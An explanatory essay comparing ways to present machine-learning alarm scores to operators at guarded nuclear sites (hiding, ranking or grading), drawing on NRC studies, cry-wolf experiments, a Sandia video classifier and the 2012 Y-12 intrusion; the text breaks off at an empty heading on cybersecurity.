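# Hiding, Ranking or Grading Security Alarms: How a Classifier's Output Should Reach the Operator

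## Security alarms, classifier scores and the three display designs

An intrusion detection system detects people entering a site without permission. At a nuclear facility, it consists of sensors along the perimeter and inside buildings, cameras, and a display in the central alarm station, the staffed room where an operator judges the alarms. Many alarms have harmless causes, such as an animal or the wind. A machine-learning classifier can estimate how likely each alarm is to be genuine before the operator sees it. The people who run the site can use this estimate to hide the alarms that look harmless, rank all the alarms by likelihood, or show every alarm with a grade that indicates its likelihood. Classifiers make mistakes, and each design exposes the site to those mistakes in a different way.

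### From the fence to the alarm station

*Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical report for sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides detection into sensing, alarm communication and assessment. Suppose that something pushes against a perimeter fence at night. A vibration sensor on the fence turns the movement into an electrical signal and raises an alarm if the signal passes a preset level. The alarm travels to the central alarm station, where a display shows the operator which stretch of the perimeter it came from.

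The operator now has to find out what caused the alarm, usually by looking at video of the place. Security staff call this assessment. According to NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*, a web page for the same sites, guards in towers or officers who go to the zone can also assess an alarm, and video works better with a recorder that instantly replays the moment of the alarm. Replay helps because a running intruder may have left the picture by the time the operator looks. If the video shows a fox, no response is needed. If it shows a person, the operator calls out the response force and can tell them how many intruders there are, where they are and what weapons they carry.

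Security engineers do not count a sensor's reaction as a detection until someone has assessed the alarm. In the words of the NRC report, "Detection without assessment is not considered detection." An alarm that never reaches a person therefore does not count as a detection, however well the sensor worked, which is a difficulty for any design that keeps alarms off the screen.

### Why so many alarms are harmless

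A sensor responds to a physical quantity that things other than intruders can also change. Fence vibration sensors react to any mechanical disturbance of the fence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) mentions strong wind, wind-driven rain and debris, hail, and vibration from nearby traffic and machinery. The IAEA also notes that buried seismic sensors pick up wind through fences, poles and trees, and have trouble telling a nearby footstep from a more distant vehicle.

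Microwave sensors flood a strip of ground with an electronic field and raise an alarm when something disturbs it. The NRC report lists the first few seconds of hard rain, ripples on a puddle, an aluminium can, a rabbit and a flock of birds as causes of these alarms. Dry leaves and cardboard usually blow through without effect, but wet or icy leaves may set off an alarm.

Alarms of this kind, which have a real but harmless cause, are called nuisance alarms. Bowen and colleagues use "false alarm" only for alarms that the equipment itself produces, for instance through a failed component or poor maintenance. Most research on alarms uses signal detection theory, in which a false alarm is any alarm that occurs without the event it is meant to detect, including nuisance alarms. This wider definition is more useful for judging a classifier, because an alarm takes up the operator's time in the same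 way whether it was set off by a gust of wind or a faulty circuit.

Engineers can remove some nuisance alarms at the sensor. For certain fibre-optic fence sensors, the IAEA suggests lowering the sensitivity, filtering by frequency, or counting and timing events before raising an alarm. Each of these measures risks discarding a careful intruder's faint signal along with the noise from wind. But Wickens and Colcombe observe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that designers of alarm systems in general usually set the threshold low, because they assume that a missed event is worse than a false alarm. Intruders can also add to the load on purpose. The NRC page lists "alarm stacking", which means causing many alarms in a short time, among the techniques that assessment has to withstand.

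### Where the classifier enters

A classifier between the sensor and the screen takes data about an alarm, such as the sensor's signal or video from the zone, and returns a score for how likely the alarm is to be genuine. *Reducing nuisance alarm rates from on site security systems*, an article in the trade magazine Electricity Today, recommends two technologies of this general sort to electrical utilities: video analytics, and sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors.

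NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara and colleagues, 2000) describes more exactly what happens between sensor and screen. It covers reactor control rooms, where the alarms concern pumps and pressures instead of intruders. Software first cleans the signals, for example by dropping a reading that briefly passes its limit, or by comparing related sensors to find a broken one. It then applies rules to decide which of the remaining alarms matter in the plant's present state. A low-pressure signal may be an alarm in normal operation but an expected reading during startup. What the crew then sees is a separate matter, which O'Hara and colleagues call alarm availability.

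A security classifier would take the place of the rules in the middle. Hiding, ranking and grading are choices about availability, so one can compare them with the same classifier and the same errors. The parallel with control rooms is imperfect because much of the processing there sorts true alarms by importance or removes redundant ones, whereas a security classifier estimates whether there is an intruder.

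### How a detector errs

Signal detection theory describes any detector that has to sort ambiguous observations into two classes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives a compact account of it. For example, each disturbance at the fence might receive a number for how much it resembles an intrusion. Intrusions receive higher numbers on average than harmless disturbances, but both vary, so a graph of them shows two overlapping bell-shaped curves. The overlap includes gusts that shake the fence as hard as a climber would and climbers who move so carefully that the fence hardly stirs, and no rule that uses only the number can separate them.

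The detector's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the detector is useless. The example below uses a d′ of 1.7. A detector with that sensitivity is good but far from perfect, scoring a randomly chosen genuine event higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 89 per cent of the time.

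To turn scores into alarms, someone has to choose a threshold. A genuine event above it is a hit and a genuine event below it is a miss. A harmless event above it is a false alarm, and a harmless event below it is a correct rejection. Operators cannot see these rates directly. What they experience, as Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out, is how often an alarm proves right and how often silence does. Two quantities capture this:

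Positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Negative predictive value = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students monitored a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic system with a d′ of 1.7 checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Some students had a system with a single kind of alarm. Others had one that divided the same alarms into two or three levels of likelihood. If faulty containers stand for intrusions, the system with the most levels sorts the 100 events as follows. The counts of genuine events come from the predictive values reported in the paper, rounded to whole events.

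| Score band | Events | Genuine | Harmless | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Middle | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Low | 34 | 6 | 28 | 0.18 |
| Below the alarm threshold | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0.03 |
| All events | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |

With the threshold at the bottom of the low band, the system raises 68 alarms, of which 29 are genuine and 39 are false, and it misses one genuine event. The hit rate is 29 out of 30, or 97 per cent, but the positive predictive value is only 29 out of 68, or 0.43. Silence is much more reliable than an alarm, with a negative predictive value of 31 out of 32, or 0.97.

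Raising the threshold to the bottom of the middle band halves the number of alarms to 34, of which 23 are genuine, and increases the positive predictive value to 0.68. There are 28 fewer false alarms, but misses rise from one to seven. The detector is no better or worse, because d′ is the same.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the errors cost. For a detector that works alone, the best threshold is the score at which the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable that score is for a genuine event than for a harmless one) equals a value β\*, which Douer and Meyer give in terms of gains and losses. In simplified form it is

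β\* = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the share of events that are genuine. With the numbers in the table, the lower threshold is the right one if a miss is about thirteen times as bad as a false alarm. The higher threshold is right if a miss is not quite twice as bad. Few people who guard nuclear material would accept the second valuation. But the formula leaves out the effect that a stream of false alarms has on the person who has to answer them, and this effect is a large part of the argument for hiding.

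The example makes the classifier look better than it would in practice, because it assumes that 30 in 100 events are genuine. Experiments use such a high rate to get enough genuine events to count, but the rate at guarded sites is far lower. Manzey and colleagues explain that the positive predictive value falls as genuine events become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. The table also puts the sensor's threshold and the classifier's score on one scale, although a real classifier that looked at video would have evidence the fence sensor lacks.

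### Three ways to show the same 68 alarms

The 68 alarms and their scores are taken as given. The 32 events below the alarm threshold never become alarms, so every design misses the one genuine event among them.

Hiding withholds alarms that score below a second, higher threshold. If the site places that threshold at the bottom of the middle band, the operator sees 34 alarms but not the other 34, six of which are genuine. To the operator, this is a binary alarm system, which either raises an alarm or stays silent, with a stricter threshold than before. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested a strict binary system of this kind against more lenient and more finely graded ones, so their experiment is unusually relevant to the choice between hiding and grading.

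What happens to the 34 alarms depends on whether they are filtered or suppressed. O'Hara and colleagues note that the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, but they distinguish them. In their usage, filtering an alarm means deleting it, so the crew cannot get it back. A suppressed alarm does not appear on the main display, but the crew can call it up, and the system can restore it automatically if plant conditions change. At an alarm station, a suppressed alarm from the north fence would sit in a list that the operator could open, perhaps after a second alarm from the same stretch a minute later. According to NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), reactor operators did not want alarms removed completely, partly because the logic that removed them might be wrong. Suppression lets an operator recover an alarm, but only if the operator has a reason to look and the time to do it.

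Ranking shows all 68 alarms from highest score to lowest, so the operator deals with the 16 in the high band first and reaches the 34 in the low band last. The genuine events in the low band stay on the screen, near the bottom. The order has an effect only when several alarms are waiting together, as in a storm or when an intruder deliberately sets off many at once. It then determines how long a low-scoring alarm waits.

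Grading also presents all 68, each with a label or number showing how likely it is to be genuine. The students in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues saw colours and short messages. Yellow meant that the product was "potentially" out of range, amber that it was "probably" so, and red that it was. Researchers call this a likelihood alarm system, which has two or more thresholds and gives alerts that differ in how likely they are to be genuine. Grading does not set the order of work, so an operator may take a yellow alarm before a red one because it came first or concerns a more important building.

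The NRC study uses "prioritization" for any arrangement that ranks all the alarms on some dimension and conveys their importance, so the term covers both ranking and grading. A site could also combine the two by adding labels to a sorted list. They are still worth distinguishing, because a rank only places an alarm relative to the others on the screen. The top alarm of the night may have an 18 per cent chance of being genuine, and a ranked list without labels would not show that.

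### Who misses what

When a person works with a classifier, both act as detectors and either can fail. A filter miss is a genuine event to which the classifier gives a low score, like the six in the low band. An operator miss is a genuine event that the system presents and the operator dismisses or overlooks. A joint miss is a genuine event that gets no response, whether the classifier, the operator or both erred. Only joint misses matter for the site's safety, because a filter miss does no harm if the operator looks at the alarm anyway and sees an intruder.

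How often that happens depends on what research on alarms calls compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe, who take the terms from the psychologist Joachim Meyer, describe how a low threshold produces many false alarms and few misses, so people comply less (the "cry wolf" effect) and rely more. A high threshold has the opposite effects.

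Hiding makes compliance more sensible, since 68 per cent of the alarms on the screen are genuine instead of 43 per cent, but it makes reliance riskier. Without hiding, one in 32 of the events that passed without an alarm on the screen was genuine. With hiding, the figure is seven in 66, or about one in nine, and an operator who sees fewer alarms has no obvious reason to become more suspicious when none appears. Ranking and grading don't change which events pass without an alarm, and they let the operator comply readily with some alarms and reluctantly with others.

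Besides acting on an alarm or ignoring it, an operator can cross-check it by looking at independent information before deciding. The students in the chemical plant experiment could not do this. They had five seconds, a second task, and only the system's message to go on. In a central alarm station, operators normally cross-check alarms by video, so experiments without cross-checking will tend to exaggerate how much depends on the label. But cross-checking takes time, and Manzey and colleagues expected people to skip it when an alarm seemed almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. A low grade could therefore lead a busy operator to skip the video that showed the intruder.

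An operator who opens the video may still misjudge the alarm. The NRC page warns of camouflage, shadows and people who cross the zone at speed. Some of these would also hinder a classifier that worked from the same video, so the operator may misjudge the same events that the classifier has scored low. Douer and Meyer's model assumes two detectors whose information is only partly correlated, and the second detector adds more when the correlation is weaker. A fence sensor and a camera therefore probably make a better pair than two readings of one video. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared binary alarms, likelihood alarms and automated decisions at three levels of reliability in a simulated subway checkpoint, a setting closer to this one than a chemical plant.

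In the example, hiding turns all six filter misses into joint misses unless the operator opens the list of suppressed alarms in time. Ranking and grading give the operator a chance to catch each of the six, but they also add 34 alarms to deal with. That extra work may lead the operator to overlook genuine events among the other 23, so showing every alarm leaves fewer joint misses only if the operator catches more of the six than he or she overlooks among the 23. All three designs bring a genuine event that scores high to the operator's attention, so the choice between them depends on what happens to one that scores low.

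## The case for hiding low-scoring alarms

An operator can examine only so many alarms in a shift, and people respond to alarms less readily when few are genuine. Nuisance alarms therefore cause missed intrusions, because an operator who has learned to discount alarms will sometimes discount a genuine one. If a classifier hides the alarms most likely to be harmless, the operator should respond better to the rest. Hiding increases the number of intrusions detected if the additional ones the operator catches outnumber those the classifier hides.

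### The operator's time

Engineers assessing a site's security usually assume that the operator can look at each alarm as soon as it arrives. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, dropped this assumption. Their model, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, treats alarms as a queue. Each alarm takes 45 seconds to assess, so one operator working without a break could clear 1,920 a day. In practice the queue becomes unmanageable before alarms reach that rate, because they arrive at random. Several may come at once, and the operator can't work ahead during quiet minutes.

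The model also assumes that operators respond more slowly as frequent alarms erode their trust. The operator responds at once to up to 960 alarms a day, but hesitates for 10 seconds over each alarm above that rate and for 20 seconds above 1,920. The hypothetical site is 400 metres square, with three fences and 272 sensors. Making the sensors more sensitive raises the chance that each one detects an intruder from 0.3 to 0.9, but also raises the number of alarms from 272 to 2,720 a day. The more sensitive sensors make the site safer if there are three or more operators. With only one, the probability of stopping an intruder in time eventually drops to zero, because the operator never clears the queue. Two operators can keep up until the 20-second delay sets in. With that delay, a day's 2,720 alarms take about 50 hours to clear, and two people on duty round the clock have only 48 hours between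 them.

Bandlow and colleagues had no performance data from real alarm stations, so they chose hypothetical values for the model. The model shows how an overload would happen, but not how many alarms a real station can handle.

They also estimated what each design would cost over ten years. A design with 324 sensors and five operators cost $115 million, and the same design with four operators cost $105 million, which implies about $10 million for each position. A classifier that removed enough alarms for the site to do without one position would save that sum, less its own cost. A third design, with 184 sensors and three operators, cost only $67 million. It left a work area without sensors to avoid nuisance alarms, and it did almost as well as the expensive design as long as the operators judged every alarm correctly. When they judged only 60 per cent correctly, it never reached an 80 per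 cent chance of stopping the intruder, while the larger design with four operators did, presumably because an intruder who sets off more sensors gives a fallible operator more chances. Hiding alarms takes away some of those chances, and the estimated saving on staff does not account for that.

Some evidence of overload comes from a real site, the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for the US nuclear weapons programme. Around 2012 it replaced its alarm system with a more sensitive one, called Argus, but kept many of the old sensors. *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, reports that false and nuisance alarms then rose by nearly 25 per cent. Between May 2012 and July 2014 they made up, on average, more than 35 per cent of the alarms that operators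 handled each month. Operators told the auditors that these alarms repeatedly distracted them and made them less efficient. The site added staff to compensate, at what the auditors called significant cost. The audit has no figures on whether operators overlooked genuine alarms or responded to them late as a result.

### What people do with unreliable alarms

The second argument for hiding low-scoring alarms is that operators may choose not to respond even when they have time. Psychologists have described two habits. In probability matching, people answer about the same share of alarms as they believe to be genuine. If 80 per cent of alarms have been right, they answer about 80 per cent. In extreme responding, they answer nearly all alarms or nearly none.

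When the operator can't tell a true alarm from a false one, and both kinds of error are equally harmful, extreme responding (answering all alarms or none, whichever is right more often) is the better policy. Suppose that 30 per cent of alarms are genuine. An operator who ignores them all is right 70 per cent of the time, while one who answers 30 per cent of them at random is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

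Manzey and colleagues tested which habit people follow. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm system judged containers while the students also did mental arithmetic. The system always caught 80 per cent of the faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5 to 81 per cent, which gave five groups with positive predictive values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback and saw a table of the system's hits and errors. They then judged 200 more without being able to check whether an alarm was right. A correct decision earned two points, and a miss or a false alarm lost two.

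In the second half of the test, students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.1 answered about 16 per cent of them. The rate jumped between 0.5 and 0.7, and students in the 0.7 and 0.9 groups answered almost all of their alarms. These averages look much like probability matching, but most of the students (35 of 56) were extreme responders, who answered or ignored at least 90 per cent of alarms. Only one student in 12 answered nearly every alarm at a predictive value of 0.5, compared with at least 90 per cent of students at 0.9.

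The groups most relevant to the cry wolf effect are the three in which half of the alarms or fewer were genuine. Of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The 16 with a mixed strategy responded somewhat more often than they would have by matching their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. When half of the alarms were genuine, for instance, they answered 66 per cent. A group's average response rate is therefore roughly proportional to how often alarms are genuine, but an individual's often is not. This makes showing every alarm riskier, since the operator on duty on a given night may be one who ignores nearly every alarm.

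The experiment probably overstates how readily a guard would do this. Manzey and colleagues point out that their scoring penalized a miss no more than a false alarm, which may have encouraged students to ignore alarms. Guards at a nuclear site know that a miss could be a catastrophe.

### How much hiding could recover

The previous section's example of 100 events shows how the trade would work. Suppose the operator matches probabilities and cannot tell which alarms are genuine. The number of genuine events caught is then the number of genuine alarms on the screen multiplied by the positive predictive value.

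| Alarms shown | Genuine alarms among them | Positive predictive value | Genuine events the operator catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 29 | 0.43 | 12 |
| The 34 with the highest scores | 23 | 0.68 | 16 |
| The 16 with the highest scores | 14 | 0.88 | 12 |

Hiding the lower half of the alarms discards six genuine ones, but the operator catches about three more events than before. Hiding still more alarms eliminates the gain. An operator who began to answer every alarm once most were genuine would catch all 23 remaining events. In general, hiding the lower half helps if it raises the operator's response rate by more than about a quarter, because the filter reduces the number of genuine alarms from 29 to 23. A strict binary system left the fewest joint misses in a laboratory comparison of strict, lenient and graded systems.

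A guarded site may not get the same benefit. Intrusions there are so rare that even a good filter leaves almost all the displayed alarms false. Manzey and colleagues tested no predictive value below 0.1, and the jump in responding came between 0.5 and 0.7. Their results give no reason to expect an operator to respond much better if one alarm in a thousand were genuine instead of one in ten thousand.

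### When the operator can check the alarm

The evidence for the cry wolf effect is also weaker when operators can check alarms themselves, as they normally can in a central alarm station. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the system was right. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do the arithmetic. The effect nearly vanished. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, the students checked almost all of them and made the right decision 98 per cent of the time. They would accept a one-in-ten risk of answering a false alarm but not of ignoring a true one, although both errors lost them the same number of points.

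All this checking took time from the arithmetic task. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. So in this setting, nuisance alarms took up students' attention but didn't cause many misses.

A third experiment, with 60 students, made each check take about 14 seconds. This changed little, and only three students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. The fourth experiment kept the shorter check but gave another 60 students a third task, and the cry wolf effect partly returned. When nine in ten alarms were false, students ignored many more of them than before, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored over 90 per cent. When seven in ten were false, checking was still the most common response.

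The argument for hiding alarms at an alarm station therefore depends on workload. Nuisance alarms may be a large part of the operator's workload, so hiding them could prevent the conditions under which people stop checking, but the extra work in the fourth experiment came from a separate task, not from extra alarms. Manzey and colleagues instead recommend making alarms easy to check and keeping the operator's workload moderate. A site could do that with better video or a second operator, without hiding any alarms.

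The laboratory task was also easier than alarm station work in two ways. The students could always resolve their doubts by looking at the image, whereas video of a dark fence in the rain may leave an operator unsure. The students also worked for only minutes at a time, while an operator on a night shift may check harmless alarms for hours. Both differences make real operators more likely to stop checking carefully, but nobody has measured how much more likely. Bandlow and colleagues note that there is little data even on how well alarm station operators can spot a target on a monitor.

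### Sandia's temporal classifier

Hiding also needs a classifier good enough to trust with the decision. *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* (Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Sandia was developing for this purpose. When a sensor raises an alarm, the system sends the video leading up to it to the classifier instead of alerting the operator. If the classifier is highly confident that the cause is harmless, the system logs the alarm but doesn't display it. If the classifier is less sure, the operator may receive a warning with the classifier's best guess and can review the alarm. If the classifier is confident that there is an intruder, the operator gets an alert. The plan therefore hides the lowest-scoring alarms and uses something like grading for the rest.

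The classifier is "temporal" because it judges a sequence of frames and not a single picture. It first cuts the video into clips of equal length. A neural network already trained on a wide variety of images then turns each frame into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. Two further networks read these lists in order:

- A long short-term memory network learns, at each step, how much of the earlier frames to remember, what to add from the current one and what to pass on.
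- A liquid state machine feeds the frames into a web of randomly connected nodes. The activity in the web at any moment reflects all the frames so far, and training adjusts only the final layer, which reads that activity.

Each network estimates the probability that the clip shows a person, and the system averages the two estimates.

Galiardi and colleagues tested it on i-LIDS, a library of surveillance videos, using scenes of a fence line by day and by night, in sun and in rain, with animals and with people who walked, ran, rolled or carried things. The task was to sort clips into "person" and "background". On clips of ten frames, taken at every fifth frame of the video, the long short-term memory network was right about 93.1 per cent of the time and the liquid state machine 92.3 per cent. Given only one frame, they fell to 88.0 and 90.6 per cent, so seeing movement helped. Averaging the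 two did not help, as the combined accuracy in every test was exactly midway between their separate accuracies.

These figures don't show whether the classifier could safely hide alarms. Accuracy counts a missed person and a false alarm equally, but missed people matter far more when alarms are hidden. If half of the clips showed a person, an accuracy of 93 per cent could mean that the classifier missed none of those clips or as many as one in seven. Galiardi and colleagues plot the two error rates but give no numbers for detections or nuisance alarms. They also did not test their proposed rule, which would hide only the alarms that the classifier is very confident about. The safety of that rule depends on the share of genuine intrusions it would hide, which could be much lower than the overall error rate.

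The temporal method also did worse than Sandia's earlier classifier, which had judged the same kind of video frame by frame. Galiardi and colleagues suggest using that earlier network to prepare the frames for the temporal ones. The networks they used for this step instead date from the mid-2010s, so the results are a poor guide to the limits of current video recognition. A newer classifier would still have to be tested for how often it misses people, on video from the site that plans to use it.

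### The 2012 intrusion at Y-12

People who worry about nuisance alarms often cite the break-in at Y-12 on 28 July 2012. Before dawn, three peace activists cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. The alarms worked, but the guards failed to act on them properly. *At Oak Ridge* (Schneider, 2014) reports that an official spokesman later told the trade press that the site's Argus system had received all the alarms.

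The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes two mistakes that look like the cry wolf effect. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or the viewing glass. Another, posted near where the intruders came in, checked the area with a movable camera, which site policy did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the intruders cutting through the barriers, but the officer did not notice them.

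So guards did discount genuine alarms, but the inquiry's only evidence that nuisance alarms had taught them to do so is the opinion of one senior official. He or she thought that false alarms, together with the overuse of guards to stand in for broken equipment, "may have led to complacency". The inquiry also gives other reasons for the failure. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. Officers heard the intruders hammering on the wall and took them for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without notice. According to Schneider, the contractor that ran the site gave another reason, which was that Argus had been fully in use only since May, its display could get crowded, and the operator on duty was still getting used to it.

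Other sources link the failure to false alarms more firmly. In the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), one member of Congress speaks of "sky-high" rates of false and nuisance alarms and another of hundreds of false alarms a day. The Center for Public Integrity's investigative article *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex* states that later investigations found that persistent false alarms had taught staff to ignore the sensors. The Inspector General's inquiry does not support so strong a claim. Y-12 clearly shows people failing to respond to genuine alarms at a site with many false ones, but it is weak evidence that the false alarms caused that failure.

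It is also unclear whether hiding alarms would have helped. A classifier analyzing video from the movable camera might have detected the people the officer overlooked. But it would have had no video from the broken camera, and a filter that treated missing video as a sign of harmlessness would have made matters worse. The case does count against one alternative to hiding. For high-risk settings where operators can't check alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm, however unreliable. Y-12 already had protocols for assessing alarms, but the officers did not follow them.

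### An alarm that nobody sees

The main objection to hiding alarms is that operators cannot assess an alarm they never see, whereas an operator who sees too many may still look at the right one. The site may also have a duty to assess every alarm.

Defenders of hiding reply that an intruder gets in just as easily when a tired operator dismisses an alarm as when software withholds it, so the operator's misses should count as well as the classifier's. They are right, and that is why designs are compared by their joint misses. But the argument supports hiding only if operators would have ignored the hidden alarms. Many would have in the first of the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, but hardly any would have in the second, where people could check.

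A classifier's misses are also more predictable than an operator's. Operators vary from one another and from night to night, so one may notice an alarm that another would dismiss. A classifier with a fixed threshold treats similar events the same way, so if it scores one cautious intruder low, it will probably score another low too. An adversary can also try to keep their activity below a fixed threshold.

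Another argument for hiding low-scoring alarms is that showing them is useful only if the operator can correct the classifier, and people who work with an automatic aid often do worse than the aid would alone. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted products by the length of bars on a screen, with advice from an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Those with the better aid did not follow it enough. They trusted their own judgement about as much as the aid, although their judgement was less accurate. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right improved both their use of the aid and their results.

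If a classifier were clearly better than an operator with video, this would be a good reason to let it dispose of some alarms on its own, but Sandia's tests did not compare the two. The students with the worse aid also followed its advice, even though they would have done better without it, and feedback did not stop them. An alarm station would have trouble providing such feedback because real intrusions are so rare.

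Operators would also need to trust silence less, because hiding alarms makes it less reliable, as in the 100-event example. People can make this adjustment if they know about the change. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose system had a negative predictive value of 0.98 almost never checked when it was silent, while those with a value of 0.93 checked about 40 per cent of the time. The latter figure fell to about 9 per cent when the students also had the third task. These students had practised with feedback and had seen the system's record of misses. Operators at a guarded site would know how far to trust silence only if someone audited the hidden alarms and told them the results.

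## The case for ranking alarms

A site that hides alarms has to choose a threshold in advance. Ranking needs no threshold, because the operator works down the list from the top. If the operator has time to check every alarm, a genuine alarm with a low score is only delayed. If not, the alarms left unchecked are those the classifier rated least likely to be genuine, which is better than leaving whichever alarms came last.

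### A threshold that moves with the workload

A ranked display is a queue in which the operator's next alarm is always the highest-scoring one still waiting, even if others have waited longer. Only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 produce the same queue as 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so a site can rank alarms without knowing how likely an alarm with a given score is to be genuine.

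In effect, ranking hides the alarms below a threshold that rises and falls with the workload. Suppose the operator has time for 120 assessments in a shift. If 200 alarms come in on a quiet night, the operator assesses the top 60 per cent, but if a storm brings 600, only the top 20 per cent. The operator would therefore assess an alarm in the middle of the quiet night's list, where it is about 100th, but miss one with the same score in the storm, where it is about 300th.

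A fixed threshold suits only one of these nights. Hiding the lowest 40 per cent of alarms would suit the quiet night, but would leave the operator with 360 in the storm, three times as many as he or she could assess. Hiding the lowest 80 per cent would suit the storm, but on the quiet night the operator would see only 40 alarms and would have time to assess 80 of the hidden ones.

How far the threshold rises depends on the scores of the extra alarms. If the classifier recognizes wind and ranks all 400 storm alarms at the bottom, a genuine alarm in the middle of the original 200 keeps its place, and the operator still reaches it. The example also treats a shift's alarms as a single list, but in practice they arrive through the night. An operator may clear the list during a lull and fall behind in the next gust, so whether they assess a low-scoring alarm depends partly on what else is waiting.

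The first section's example of 68 alarms, 29 of them genuine, shows roughly what ranking can gain. The table below assumes that all 68 are waiting at once and that the operator correctly judges every alarm they reach. The figures are averages, rounded to whole events.

| Alarms the operator has time for | Genuine events caught in order of arrival | Genuine events caught in order of score |
|---|---|---|
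| 16 | 7 | 14 |
| 34 | 15 | 23 |
| 51 | 22 | 26 |
| 68 | 29 | 29 |

Ranking doubles the number of events an operator catches when time is shortest and adds nothing when the operator can assess every alarm. An operator with a ranked list and time to assess 34 alarms catches the same 23 events as one whose system hides the lower half. With time for 51, the operator with the ranked list catches three more, because they can use the extra time to assess alarms that the other system hides.

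Real operators don't judge every alarm correctly, and ranking leaves all the false alarms on the screen. An operator who finds that alarms at the top of the list are usually genuine may take them more seriously, but may also learn that those at the bottom are rarely worth opening and stop checking before time runs out. The experiments on the cry wolf effect in the previous section did not use sorted lists, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

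### Ranking and suppression in a reactor control room

Researchers working for the NRC compared a simple form of ranking with hiding in the same control-room study that the first section used to distinguish filtering from suppression. They tested 12 professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland, who had about ten years' experience on average, in a full control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. The operators worked in six crews of two, with one person in charge of the reactor and the other in charge of the turbine. Each crew completed 16 trials, two with each of eight alarm designs. For each design, one trial involved a fairly simple fault and the other a complex one, such as a ruptured steam generator tube.

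Four of the eight designs are relevant to the choice between ranking and hiding. In these four, software first identified alarms that the crew could probably do without. The lower level of processing set aside alarms that only reported a component's status, did not apply in the plant's current state or lasted just a moment, which roughly halved the number of alarms. The higher level also set aside alarms that repeated or followed from others, leaving about a quarter of the original number.

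Two of the four designs suppressed the alarms the software had set aside. The other two, which used "dynamic prioritization", showed them on separate low-priority screens without a sound. This ranking has only two levels, so it tests whether operators benefit from seeing the less important alarms, but not how they would work through a fully sorted list.

The researchers measured the state of the plant, how closely the crews' actions matched an expert's plan, and the operators' workload. They also stopped each trial three times, blanked the screens and questioned the operators to test how well they understood the situation. All the crews detected the faults and dealt with them effectively. The choice between suppression and prioritization made no significant difference to the state of the plant or the crews' actions.

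The choice between prioritization and suppression had small and inconsistent effects on the operators. At the lower level of processing, they rated their workload at 39 out of 100 with prioritization and 37 with suppression. At the higher level, they rated it at 37 with prioritization and 41 with suppression. Suppression gave operators a better understanding of the situation early in a trial but a poorer one later. The NRC researchers attributed the modest effects to the quality of all the designs, the amount of other information in the control room, and the operators' ability to adapt their work to the display. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed a small difference.

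The operators' opinions were clearer, with ten of the 12 preferring suppression. They found little of use in the low-priority list and worried that it might distract them or that someone might read the wrong list. But they wanted to be able to open a list of the suppressed alarms, because they used minor alarms to confirm, for example, that everything had happened as it should after a reactor trip.

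Some of their other comments raise problems for any long ranked list. Operators disliked scrolling past the first page, and many stopped doing so when they were busy, so a low-ranked alarm on the second page was effectively hidden from them. Operators also wanted to see alarms in the order they occurred, because the sequence showed how a fault had begun and spread. At a guarded site, successive alarms at the outer fence, the inner fence and a door might trace an intruder's path, but sorting by score could scatter them across the list.

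The operators' preference for suppression is weak evidence for hiding alarms at a guarded site. Engineers wrote the suppression rules from their knowledge of how the plant worked, and across all the scenarios the operators identified nothing important among the alarms the rules set aside. The experiment therefore did not test the equivalent of a filter miss, in which the one alarm that matters ends up in the low-priority list. A serious plant fault also sets off many alarms, so a crew can overlook one and still notice the fault, whereas a careful intruder may set off only one.

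### Ranking alerts in cybersecurity

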